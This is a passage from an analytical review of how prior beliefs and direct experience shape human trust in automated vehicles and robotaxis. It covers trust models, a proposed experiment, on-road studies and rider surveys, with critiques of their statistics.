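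The strength of a prior belief therefore depends on whether the rides that contradict it are good or bad. To illustrate their model, Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. If a and b add up to 100, the prior has the same weight as five successes but only two failures. Bad rides would then weaken a reassuring belief much faster than good rides would weaken an alarming one. This matters for the comparison in the 2025 experiment, which measured experience by the effect of errors, because good rides may have a much smaller effect.

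As trials accumulate, the starting values drop out of the formula. For a system with reliability R, predicted trust settles at

R × S / (R × S + (1 − R) × F)

With the same illustrative weights and a reliability of 90%, this is 18 / (18 + 5) = 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the person believed at first. Experience has replaced the prior, but it hasn't made trust match the system's reliability.

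The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on that scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models that Guo and Yang had adapted to use the same information. They attribute the lower error partly to the way trust stabilizes over time, since an early failure changes it more than a late one.

Some people did not fit this pattern. Four of the 39 reported very low trust almost throughout, although the system was right most of the time. The researchers call them disbelievers, as distinct from oscillators, whose trust fluctuated widely. The disbelievers may have held a firm prior belief, or they may simply have been distrustful people. The data can't separate these explanations, because the researchers estimated a and b from the trust ratings and did not change or separately measure prior beliefs.

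Hearsay can enter such a model in the same way as direct experience. *TIP* (2023), which covers teams of several people and robots, draws on online reputation systems, where a buyer who has never dealt with a seller can use other people's experience. A passenger who hears about a friend's ten rides could likewise add them to her own count, perhaps giving them less weight than her own.

First-order models make a different assumption about how a prior fades. Trust at each step is a fixed share, h, of trust at the previous step, plus a contribution from what has just happened, so the starting level has a weight of h^k after k steps. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) found a model of this type to be a reasonable approximation for every participant. Such a model predicts that a failure lowers trust by the same amount after 50 successes as after one, whereas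 in Guo and Yang's model the later failure does less damage. A company whose regular passengers encounter a rare error would therefore get different advice depending on which model it used.

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* applies first-order equations to driving. Sixteen participants supervised a simulated Level 3 car and rated their trust, perceived risk and workload at intersections. In the fitted equations, trust carried over almost completely from one second to the next and typically changed more slowly than perceived risk.

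When each step lasts only a second, "almost completely" can describe very different rates of decay. If 99% of trust carries over each second, less than 1% of the starting level remains after eight minutes, but if 99.9% carries over, 62% remains. A small error in the estimate can therefore change the conclusion about whether a prior belief vanishes during a short drive or mostly survives it.

This experiment has two further limits as evidence on belief and experience. The car never made an error, so the equations have terms for construction zones instead of success and failure. Trust tended to fall in these zones even though the car handled them correctly. The researchers also discarded the first part of each drive, when a prior belief would have been easiest to see, because ratings were still settling after the automation became available.

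The equations fitted all three ratings well for nine of the 16 drivers. For seven of those nine, the researchers estimated the equations from the first half of a drive and used them to predict the second half. The predictions met the same standard for only one driver. It is too early to use such models to forecast how long a belief will last.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair comparison would express belief and experience in the same units. Participants could first read a report on a vehicle's test rides, then watch clips of the same vehicle. The experiment would have three factors, each with two levels:

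- **Information:** the report gives a failure rate of either 10% or 30%.
- **Performance:** the vehicle fails in either 10% or 30% of the clips.
- **Amount of experience:** participants watch either 10 clips or 40.

The information and the performance then both differ by 20 percentage points, so neither has an advantage. Each participant would see only one combination, which would give the two effects equal precision and prevent one condition from influencing ratings of another. The clips should be matched pairs of failures and successes from many scenes, like those of Ayoub and colleagues.

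Before the clips, participants would say what percentage of rides they expect to go well and how sure they are. The Beta model converts these answers into the number of observed rides that would carry as much weight as the belief. A belief of 90%, give or take 17 points, carries as much weight as about two rides, while one of 90%, give or take 6.5 points, carries as much as about 20. After the last clip, participants would rate their trust in the vehicle as a whole, since a question about the last clip would favour performance over prior beliefs.

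The sample size depends on the smallest effect that matters. Suppose the researchers choose 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and expect ratings to have a standard deviation of one point, slightly more than in the 2025 experiment. By Lakens's calculations, they need 191 people in each information group for an 80% chance of showing that an effect is smaller than 0.3 points, if the true effect is zero. To run this test separately after 10 clips and after 40, they need about 96 people in each of the eight combinations, or 768 in all. That is too many for most driving simulators but feasible online, where Scharowski and colleagues recruited nearly twice as many.

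The researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting data. For each amount of experience, they would report the effects of information and performance, the difference between the two effects with its confidence interval, and the equivalence test for information. The statistical model should treat scenes as a random factor and adjust only for characteristics measured before participants read the report. The researchers should also keep participants who fail the manipulation check in the analysis. Montgomery and colleagues warn that dropping them causes the same kind of bias as adjusting for initial trust, because the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable.

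The Beta model predicts clearly different results for weak and firm beliefs. The table shows the effects of information and performance on the expected success rate, in percentage points.

| What the belief is worth | Information, 10 clips | Performance, 10 clips | Information, 40 clips | Performance, 40 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rides | 3 | 17 | 1 | 19 |
| 20 rides | 13 | 7 | 7 | 13 |

If the report creates a belief that carries as much weight as two rides, performance should have the larger effect from the start. If the belief carries as much weight as 20 rides, information should have the larger effect after 10 clips, and performance after 40. After 40 clips, information would still make a difference of seven percentage points, or about 0.4 points on the trust scale if trust follows expectation closely, and the experiment would be large enough to detect that.

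Watching 40 clips of about 26 seconds each takes about 17 minutes, while watching 10 takes about four, so participants who see more of the vehicle also have more time to forget the report. To separate the effect of experience from that of forgetting, participants who see 10 clips should watch 13 minutes of an unrelated film between the report and the clips.

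## Evidence from real roads and repeated use

Participants in an online experiment can only watch an automated vehicle. On public roads, researchers can have people ride in a real one and measure their trust before and after, but they lose much of their control. They can't choose when the vehicle makes an error, they have seldom changed what people believe before the ride, and only people willing to ride take part.

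### First rides in driverless taxis

*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 people who took their first ride in a driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China, in late 2023. The Pony.ai taxi had nobody at the wheel and covered about 15 km of city streets in 40 minutes. Two experimenters rode along. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13).

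Part of this rise may come from a change in the questions. Before the ride, participants rated statements such as "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards they rated "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle". Four of the six statements changed in this way, from a prediction about automated vehicles to a report on one trip. A passenger can feel safe for 40 minutes without raising her expectations of how safe the next ride will be. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without taking a ride, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the ride itself.

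*Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort* (Xie, Wang and He, 2025) used the same questionnaire but gave 16 first-time passengers two rides, at least three days apart. Participants answered before and after each ride. Trust rose by 0.55 points over the first ride, and before the second ride it was 0.38 points higher than before the first (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.69). Because the two "before" questionnaires had identical wording, the 0.38-point rise is better evidence that one smooth ride leaves people more trusting days later. It may be smaller than the 0.55-point rise because some trust faded within days, or because of the questionnaires' wording.

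The second ride added only about 0.2 points, which was not significant. With 16 people, this doesn't rule out an effect, but the gain seems to have been smaller than on the first ride (p = .04). (The F value printed for this comparison, .08, can't be right, but 5.08 would fit.) The updating rule for beliefs predicts a smaller second gain, since each success changes an expectation less than the one before.

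Participants learned less about the taxi's driving on these trips than ordinary passengers might. The experiment was mainly about motion sickness, so the team chose people prone to it and had them watch documentaries throughout. Their pay depended on how well they answered questions about the films. Their trust may have risen mostly because they arrived without incident.

For *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues asked 30 first-time passengers to think aloud and rate their trust every two minutes during a ride. Trust fluctuated in 16 of them, rose in 11, stayed constant in two and fell in one. Twelve passengers gave 26 explanations for small drops in trust that an average taken at the end of the ride would not show. One complained that the taxi tended to stay in the middle lane and was "not smart enough", another that it didn't slow down going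 downhill, and a third that it cut across a bus's path at a junction.

The passengers' explanations also suggest that expectations affected how they interpreted the driving. Two participants said that they expected sudden manoeuvres from a robotaxi and that these didn't affect their trust. One of them felt more comfortable knowing that such taxis operate only in restricted areas. The researchers also list existing mistrust among the reasons for drops in trust. This fits Lee and See's view that predisposition shapes how people interpret new evidence, although people are not always right about why their own ratings change.

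The think-aloud study and the 2024 study both had 20 men and 10 women aged 18 to 36, with nearly the same average age, on rides of the same length with the same company and under the same ethics approval. They may describe the same rides, so the think-aloud study doesn't count as independent confirmation of the 2024 result. *Users’ Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride*, another on-road study, published in *Human Factors* in February 2026, investigates how passengers' characteristics, system design and traffic affect trust over the course of a first ride.

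Most passengers in Guangzhou were in their twenties, but trust can also rise among older people. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, 85 older adults reported more trust and less suspicion after riding in an automated shuttle. Their intention to use such vehicles did not rise significantly once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

### Whether earlier attitudes still predict trust after a ride

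Average trust can rise while sceptics and enthusiasts remain as far apart as they were. In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues found that people with more open personalities trusted the taxi more, by about 0.38 points for each point on the openness scale. They also tested whether the ride changed this difference, but statistical model selection dropped that term, so there is no sign that the gap closed. Model selection also dropped participants' self-reported knowledge of automated vehicles. However, neither openness nor knowledge is a belief about danger, and 30 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect of either dropped term.

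Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, provide more direct evidence. They put 30 drivers who had never used Level 3 automation into a Mercedes-Benz on a German motorway in commuter traffic. The drivers answered the trust questions after watching a two-minute video about the system, and again after the drive. Trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale, and mistrust, measured separately, fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The conditions were easy, since the system worked only below 60 km/h and behind another vehicle, and it stayed on for about three minutes at a time on average.

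General attitudes to technology had no significant effect on trust, but most participants were already enthusiastic about technology, which left few sceptics to compare them with. A better test is whether drivers who trusted the car more beforehand still trusted it more afterwards. The paper doesn't report this correlation, but its published figures are enough to calculate it. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after the drive, and r is the correlation, then

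variance of individual changes = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

For trust, the standard deviations were 1.08 and 0.60, and the reported t statistic implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.13. Therefore

r = (1.08² + 0.60² − 1.13²) / (2 × 1.08 × 0.60) = 0.19

After a few minutes of good driving, a driver who had started one point more trusting than another was, on average, only about 0.1 points more trusting. Differences in mistrust shrank less. A one-point difference beforehand became a difference of a little over half a point, and the correlation between mistrust before and after was 0.48.

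Both correlations are imprecise because the sample had only 30 people. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.18 to 0.52 for trust and from 0.14 to 0.71 for mistrust, so the true values could be equal. Trust after the drive was also close to the top of the scale, so scores could not vary much. But the result fits Scharowski and colleagues' finding that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and it suggests that measuring only trust could miss some remaining wariness.

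Perceived safety rose only from 4.43 to 4.70, which was not significant (p = .117), while trust rose by more than a point. This difference would be expected if people learn from a short drive how a car behaves but learn little about how often such cars crash.

For *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked 33 pedestrians to cross a road in Guangzhou repeatedly for 20 minutes, at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, among robotaxis and other traffic. Participants who said they would feel comfortable interacting with automated vehicles as pedestrians trusted them more. Each extra point of comfort went with 0.69 more points of trust before the crossings and 0.82 more after. This appears to show prior attitudes becoming more important with experience, and the researchers suggest that good experience had strengthened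 people's prior impressions. But participants answered the questions about comfort after the crossings, so their answers may reflect those 20 minutes as much as their prior beliefs.

Chang and colleagues also write that trust rose overall, but they don't say by how much on average. Their results table lists the change over time as non-significant (p = .2). That p-value doesn't show whether average trust rose, because in a model of this kind it normally applies to someone who scores zero for comfort, and the lowest possible score is 1.

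There is even less evidence on behaviour. Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Want a Ride?*, tested 12 people in an automated car and found that their attitudes to automated driving did not affect how often they intervened or where they looked. With 12 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a substantial influence.

### From a first drive to regular use

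Well before driverless taxis were available, researchers studied how people used adaptive cruise control over longer periods. In *Designer Driving*, an early simulator study by Kazi, Stanton and colleagues, 15 students drove with it for five minutes a day on ten days. The system worked every day for one group of five, on half the days for another and never for the last. When it failed, the car suddenly accelerated after passing 50 mph.

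Trust in the reliable group rose from "moderate" to "quite high" during the first week and then levelled off. The other two groups stayed close to "moderate" throughout, even the students whose car accelerated by itself every day. All of them had read a manual that described a working system, so they may have continued to trust it somewhat.

Another possible explanation is that the questionnaire averages ten ratings, including how predictable the system is and how confident the driver is in her own rating. A system that fails every day is very predictable, and a driver can be quite sure that she distrusts it, so high scores on these items could offset low scores on the others.

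The comparison between the groups is weak. Kazi and colleagues tested for a difference on each of the ten days and found one only on day seven. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The students' daily ratings are better evidence that trust takes several sessions to develop than that reliability determines its final level.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, took the question onto real roads. Fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times within two months. Trust followed a power law, which means that after n drives it is roughly

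trust = a × nᵇ

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of the number of drives then multiplies trust by the same factor. If b were 0.1, for example, the factor would be about 1.07, so the second drive alone would raise trust by 7%, and it would take the third and fourth together to raise it by another 7%. Trust levelled off after the fifth drive, which was 185 km or three and a half hours of driving, and did not decline afterwards.

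If trust in driverless taxis develops in the same way, a 40-minute ride covers only the early period, when trust rises fastest. Passengers have less to learn than drivers, though, and the much smaller gain on the second taxi ride suggests that their trust may level off sooner. The drivers in the 2015 study had also read the owner's manual, so they already knew the system's limitations. In Beggiato and Krems's earlier simulator study, drivers who had read an idealised description of the system lost trust over repeated drives instead.

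Experience with Level 2 cars can also lower trust. For *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (2018), Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues questioned 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. They answered questions before driving such cars on public roads, immediately afterwards and two weeks later, rating how much they trusted the car to handle 12 situations without their help. After a drive of about 20 minutes, trust had risen significantly for two situations and fallen for five. The table shows some of the average ratings on a five-point scale.

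| Situation | Before | After | Did participants encounter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance on a motorway | 4.21 | 4.62 | Yes |
| A curve on a motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | Most did |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | No |
| A deer crossing the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | No |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | No |

The most useful result is that drivers became better at telling what the car could do from what it couldn't. In Lee and See's terms, their trust gained resolution. An average over all 12 situations would have hidden this, and researchers who asked only "How much do you trust this car?" might have found little change and concluded that experience didn't matter.

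But nobody on these drives saw the car fail to brake for a deer. Participants may have watched it drift out of its lane on a curve and concluded that it would miss other things too. The expert who sat beside them and explained how the car worked may also have told them about its limits. Walker and colleagues attribute the change to on-road experience, but the expert's briefing could account for the whole effect in situations that drivers never met.

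A more recent study, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021), analysed 1,137 online survey responses from people who use partial automation in their own cars, many of them Tesla and Toyota drivers. On a five-point scale, they gave the statement that they could trust their car an average of 3.97. The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which groups related answers into underlying factors and estimates all the links between them at once. Drivers whose perceived safety was one standard deviation higher had trust that was 0.69 standard deviations higher, and drivers with more trust used the automation more.

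These drivers rated how safe they felt after using their cars. Their ratings are a form of perceived risk, but they may result from how well the car drives, so the link doesn't establish that beliefs about risk determine trust. The direction of the link is also an assumption. Nordhoff and colleagues mention other researchers who treat trust as the cause of perceived safety, and Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) do the same in a later paper, *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*.

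*Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up that uses the same survey. It adds personality and system performance, such as how smoothly the car brakes, as possible influences on trust. This brings the model closer to comparing disposition with experience, but drivers rated their own cars' performance, and a trusting driver may overlook a jerky stop. The team also left out anyone who used the automation less than once a month. The data would therefore exclude drivers who switched the system off for good after a frightening experience, so the survey may understate how much bad performance reduces trust.

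Long-term users can also fail to act on what they know about a system's limits. For their 2024 paper, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which the driver has to supervise. Tesla had warned Beta users by email that the system might do the wrong thing at the worst time. The interviews showed that a correct understanding of the system's limits did not guarantee proper use, and the driver quoted in the paper's title admitted to using Autopilot "too liberally". The researchers recruited mainly through social media groups, which probably attract enthusiasts. Even so, the interviews are evidence that months of mostly good performance can make people less careful without changing how they would answer a questionnaire about the system's limits.

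### Surveys of riders and non-riders

Few people have experience of driverless cars. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. The survey also found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. For nearly everyone, then, trust still depends on disposition and on what they have heard about the cars or seen of them from outside.

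Other surveys compare people who have ridden in automated vehicles with people who haven't. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 US adults by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas in February and March 2026. *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, where driverless taxis are common. The market research firm J.D. Power surveyed 773 people who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one in their city, and 3,000 people nationwide, for a 2024 study summarised in InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis*.

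| Survey | Attitude | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| Guirado and colleagues | Trust the vehicles to be safe | 82% | 43–45% |
| InTransition | Confident in a fully automated vehicle | 76% | 34% |

The first two rows differ mainly because the second survey also counted people who were "somewhat" comfortable. The last two rows compare riders with non-riders in places where robotaxis operate. National figures are much lower, at 13% for trust in the Bay Area paper and 20% for confidence in J.D. Power's study, which may mean people come to trust the vehicles by seeing them on the street. But San Francisco residents differ from other Americans in many ways, and Guirado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

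They also report that 61% of their sample trusted the vehicles, but that figure depends on the share of passengers, who made up 46% of the sample. In a population where only one in five residents had ridden, the same rates of trust among passengers and non-passengers would put overall trust at about 52%.

In the Bay Area, 45% of passengers worried about malfunctions, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists, while about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. Guirado and colleagues suggest that passengers had learned from the vehicles' performance. This is possible, but people who were already confident in the technology would give the same pattern of answers, since they have no special reason to trust human drivers. *Who moves with the robotaxi*, an analysis of online comments, likewise found that passengers described positive experiences and trust, while pedestrians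 and motorists were more resistant. Commenters chose how to travel and whether to post, so their prior beliefs could also explain this difference.

### How self-selection can imitate the effect of a ride

A gap in trust between riders and non-riders can appear even if riding changes nobody's mind. Suppose 40% of a city's residents are favourable to automated vehicles. Half of the favourable residents take a ride, but only 5% of the others do. Whether or not they ride, 85% of the favourable residents trust the vehicles, and 25% of the others do. About 77% of riders would then trust the vehicles, compared with 41% of non-riders.

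| | Riders | Riders who trust | Non-riders | Non-riders who trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 2,000 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Others | 300 | 75 | 5,700 | 1,425 |
| Total | 2,300 | 1,775 (77%) | 7,700 | 3,125 (41%) |

The survey would find trust among 77% of riders and 41% of non-riders, close to the Bay Area figures, even though no ride in the example had any effect. We therefore can't use the gap between riders and non-riders to measure how much riding affects trust, although the before-and-after studies suggest that real rides do affect it.

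People who have ridden in automated vehicles differ from the wider population. According to Batur and Pendyala, 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 have ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The figures are 18.1% for people with graduate degrees and 3.1% for those with some college education, and men are more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Researchers can adjust for age, education and income, but they can adjust for what riders thought before their first trip only if someone asked them at the time.

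J.D. Power asked riders in its first robotaxi study how their trust had changed. FI Magazine reports that 47% said it had grown, 51% said it had stayed high, and 2% said they had lost trust. People often misremember their earlier opinions, and someone who enjoyed the ride may exaggerate how doubtful they used to be. But if the answers are roughly right, about half of the riders already had high trust before their first ride, which is strong evidence of self-selection.

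Companies could measure the effect of riding by giving free rides to residents chosen by lottery. Suppose 40% of winners and 10% of losers take a ride, and a later survey finds that 51% of all winners and 45% of all losers trust the vehicles. Because the winners were chosen at random, the six-point difference must come from the extra 30% who rode, provided that winning a voucher didn't affect trust in any other way. Riding therefore raised trust among those people by 6 / 0.30, or 20 percentage points. The calculation has to include winners who never used their voucher, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection. It doesn't measure the effect on people who would refuse even a free ride.

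Prior beliefs can keep people from ever riding in an automated vehicle, so those people matter when comparing belief with experience. In the invented city, a favourable attitude makes someone ten times as likely to ride.

### Real failures and publicised incidents

In both Guangzhou before-and-after studies, every ride went smoothly, and the automated vehicles at the pedestrian crossing always behaved safely. These results show how trust responds to good performance, but not how it responds to a visible failure. In most of the data that Guo and Yang modelled, a failure changed trust more than a success did, so the effect of one can't be inferred from the effect of the other. After simulated failures, trust recovered fully within one drive in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment and only partly in Mishler's. A passenger stuck across a real lane of traffic may take longer to regain trust, since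 the failure has put her in danger or at least delayed her.

Researchers can't easily wait for failures to happen. If a taxi gets stuck on one ride in 1,000, they would need about 30,000 rides to observe 30 stuck passengers. Robotaxi companies already have records on this scale. They could compare passengers whose taxi got stuck with others who took the same route on the same day without trouble, and see how many in each group book again within a month. Which passenger gets stuck is largely a matter of chance, so the groups should have held similar beliefs beforehand. Bookings measure reliance rather than trust, so the companies would also have to ask passengers about trust. J.D. Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* for 2026 covers six cities and includes questions about the first ride and about support from remote operators. Incorrect guidance from remote operators was one of the failures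 in the roadworks recording that Avetisyan and colleagues used.

Most people learn of a serious failure from the news. For the great majority, who have never ridden in an automated vehicle, these reports are prior information, while regular passengers can weigh them against their own rides. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite earlier research in which media reports of accidents influenced trust and acceptance. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that exaggerated marketing and press coverage may have encouraged drivers of Level 2 vehicles to misuse their systems.

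The Pew and TBD surveys of early 2026 each cover a single point in time, so they can't show how the robotaxi incidents of 2025 and 2026 changed trust. That would require asking the same people the same questions shortly before and after an incident. Suppose trust then fell from 80% to 76% among riders and from 40% to 30% among non-riders. Experience might have protected riders' trust against the bad news, or riders may have been more inclined to dismiss bad news before they ever took a ride.

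Researchers could also use a lottery for free rides to test whether riding makes people's trust less sensitive to alarming news. If an incident made the news some months later, they could compare how far trust fell among all the winners and all the losers. The two groups would have started with similar beliefs and read the same headlines, and would differ only in how many had ridden. A smaller fall among the winners would be good evidence that riding had this effect.
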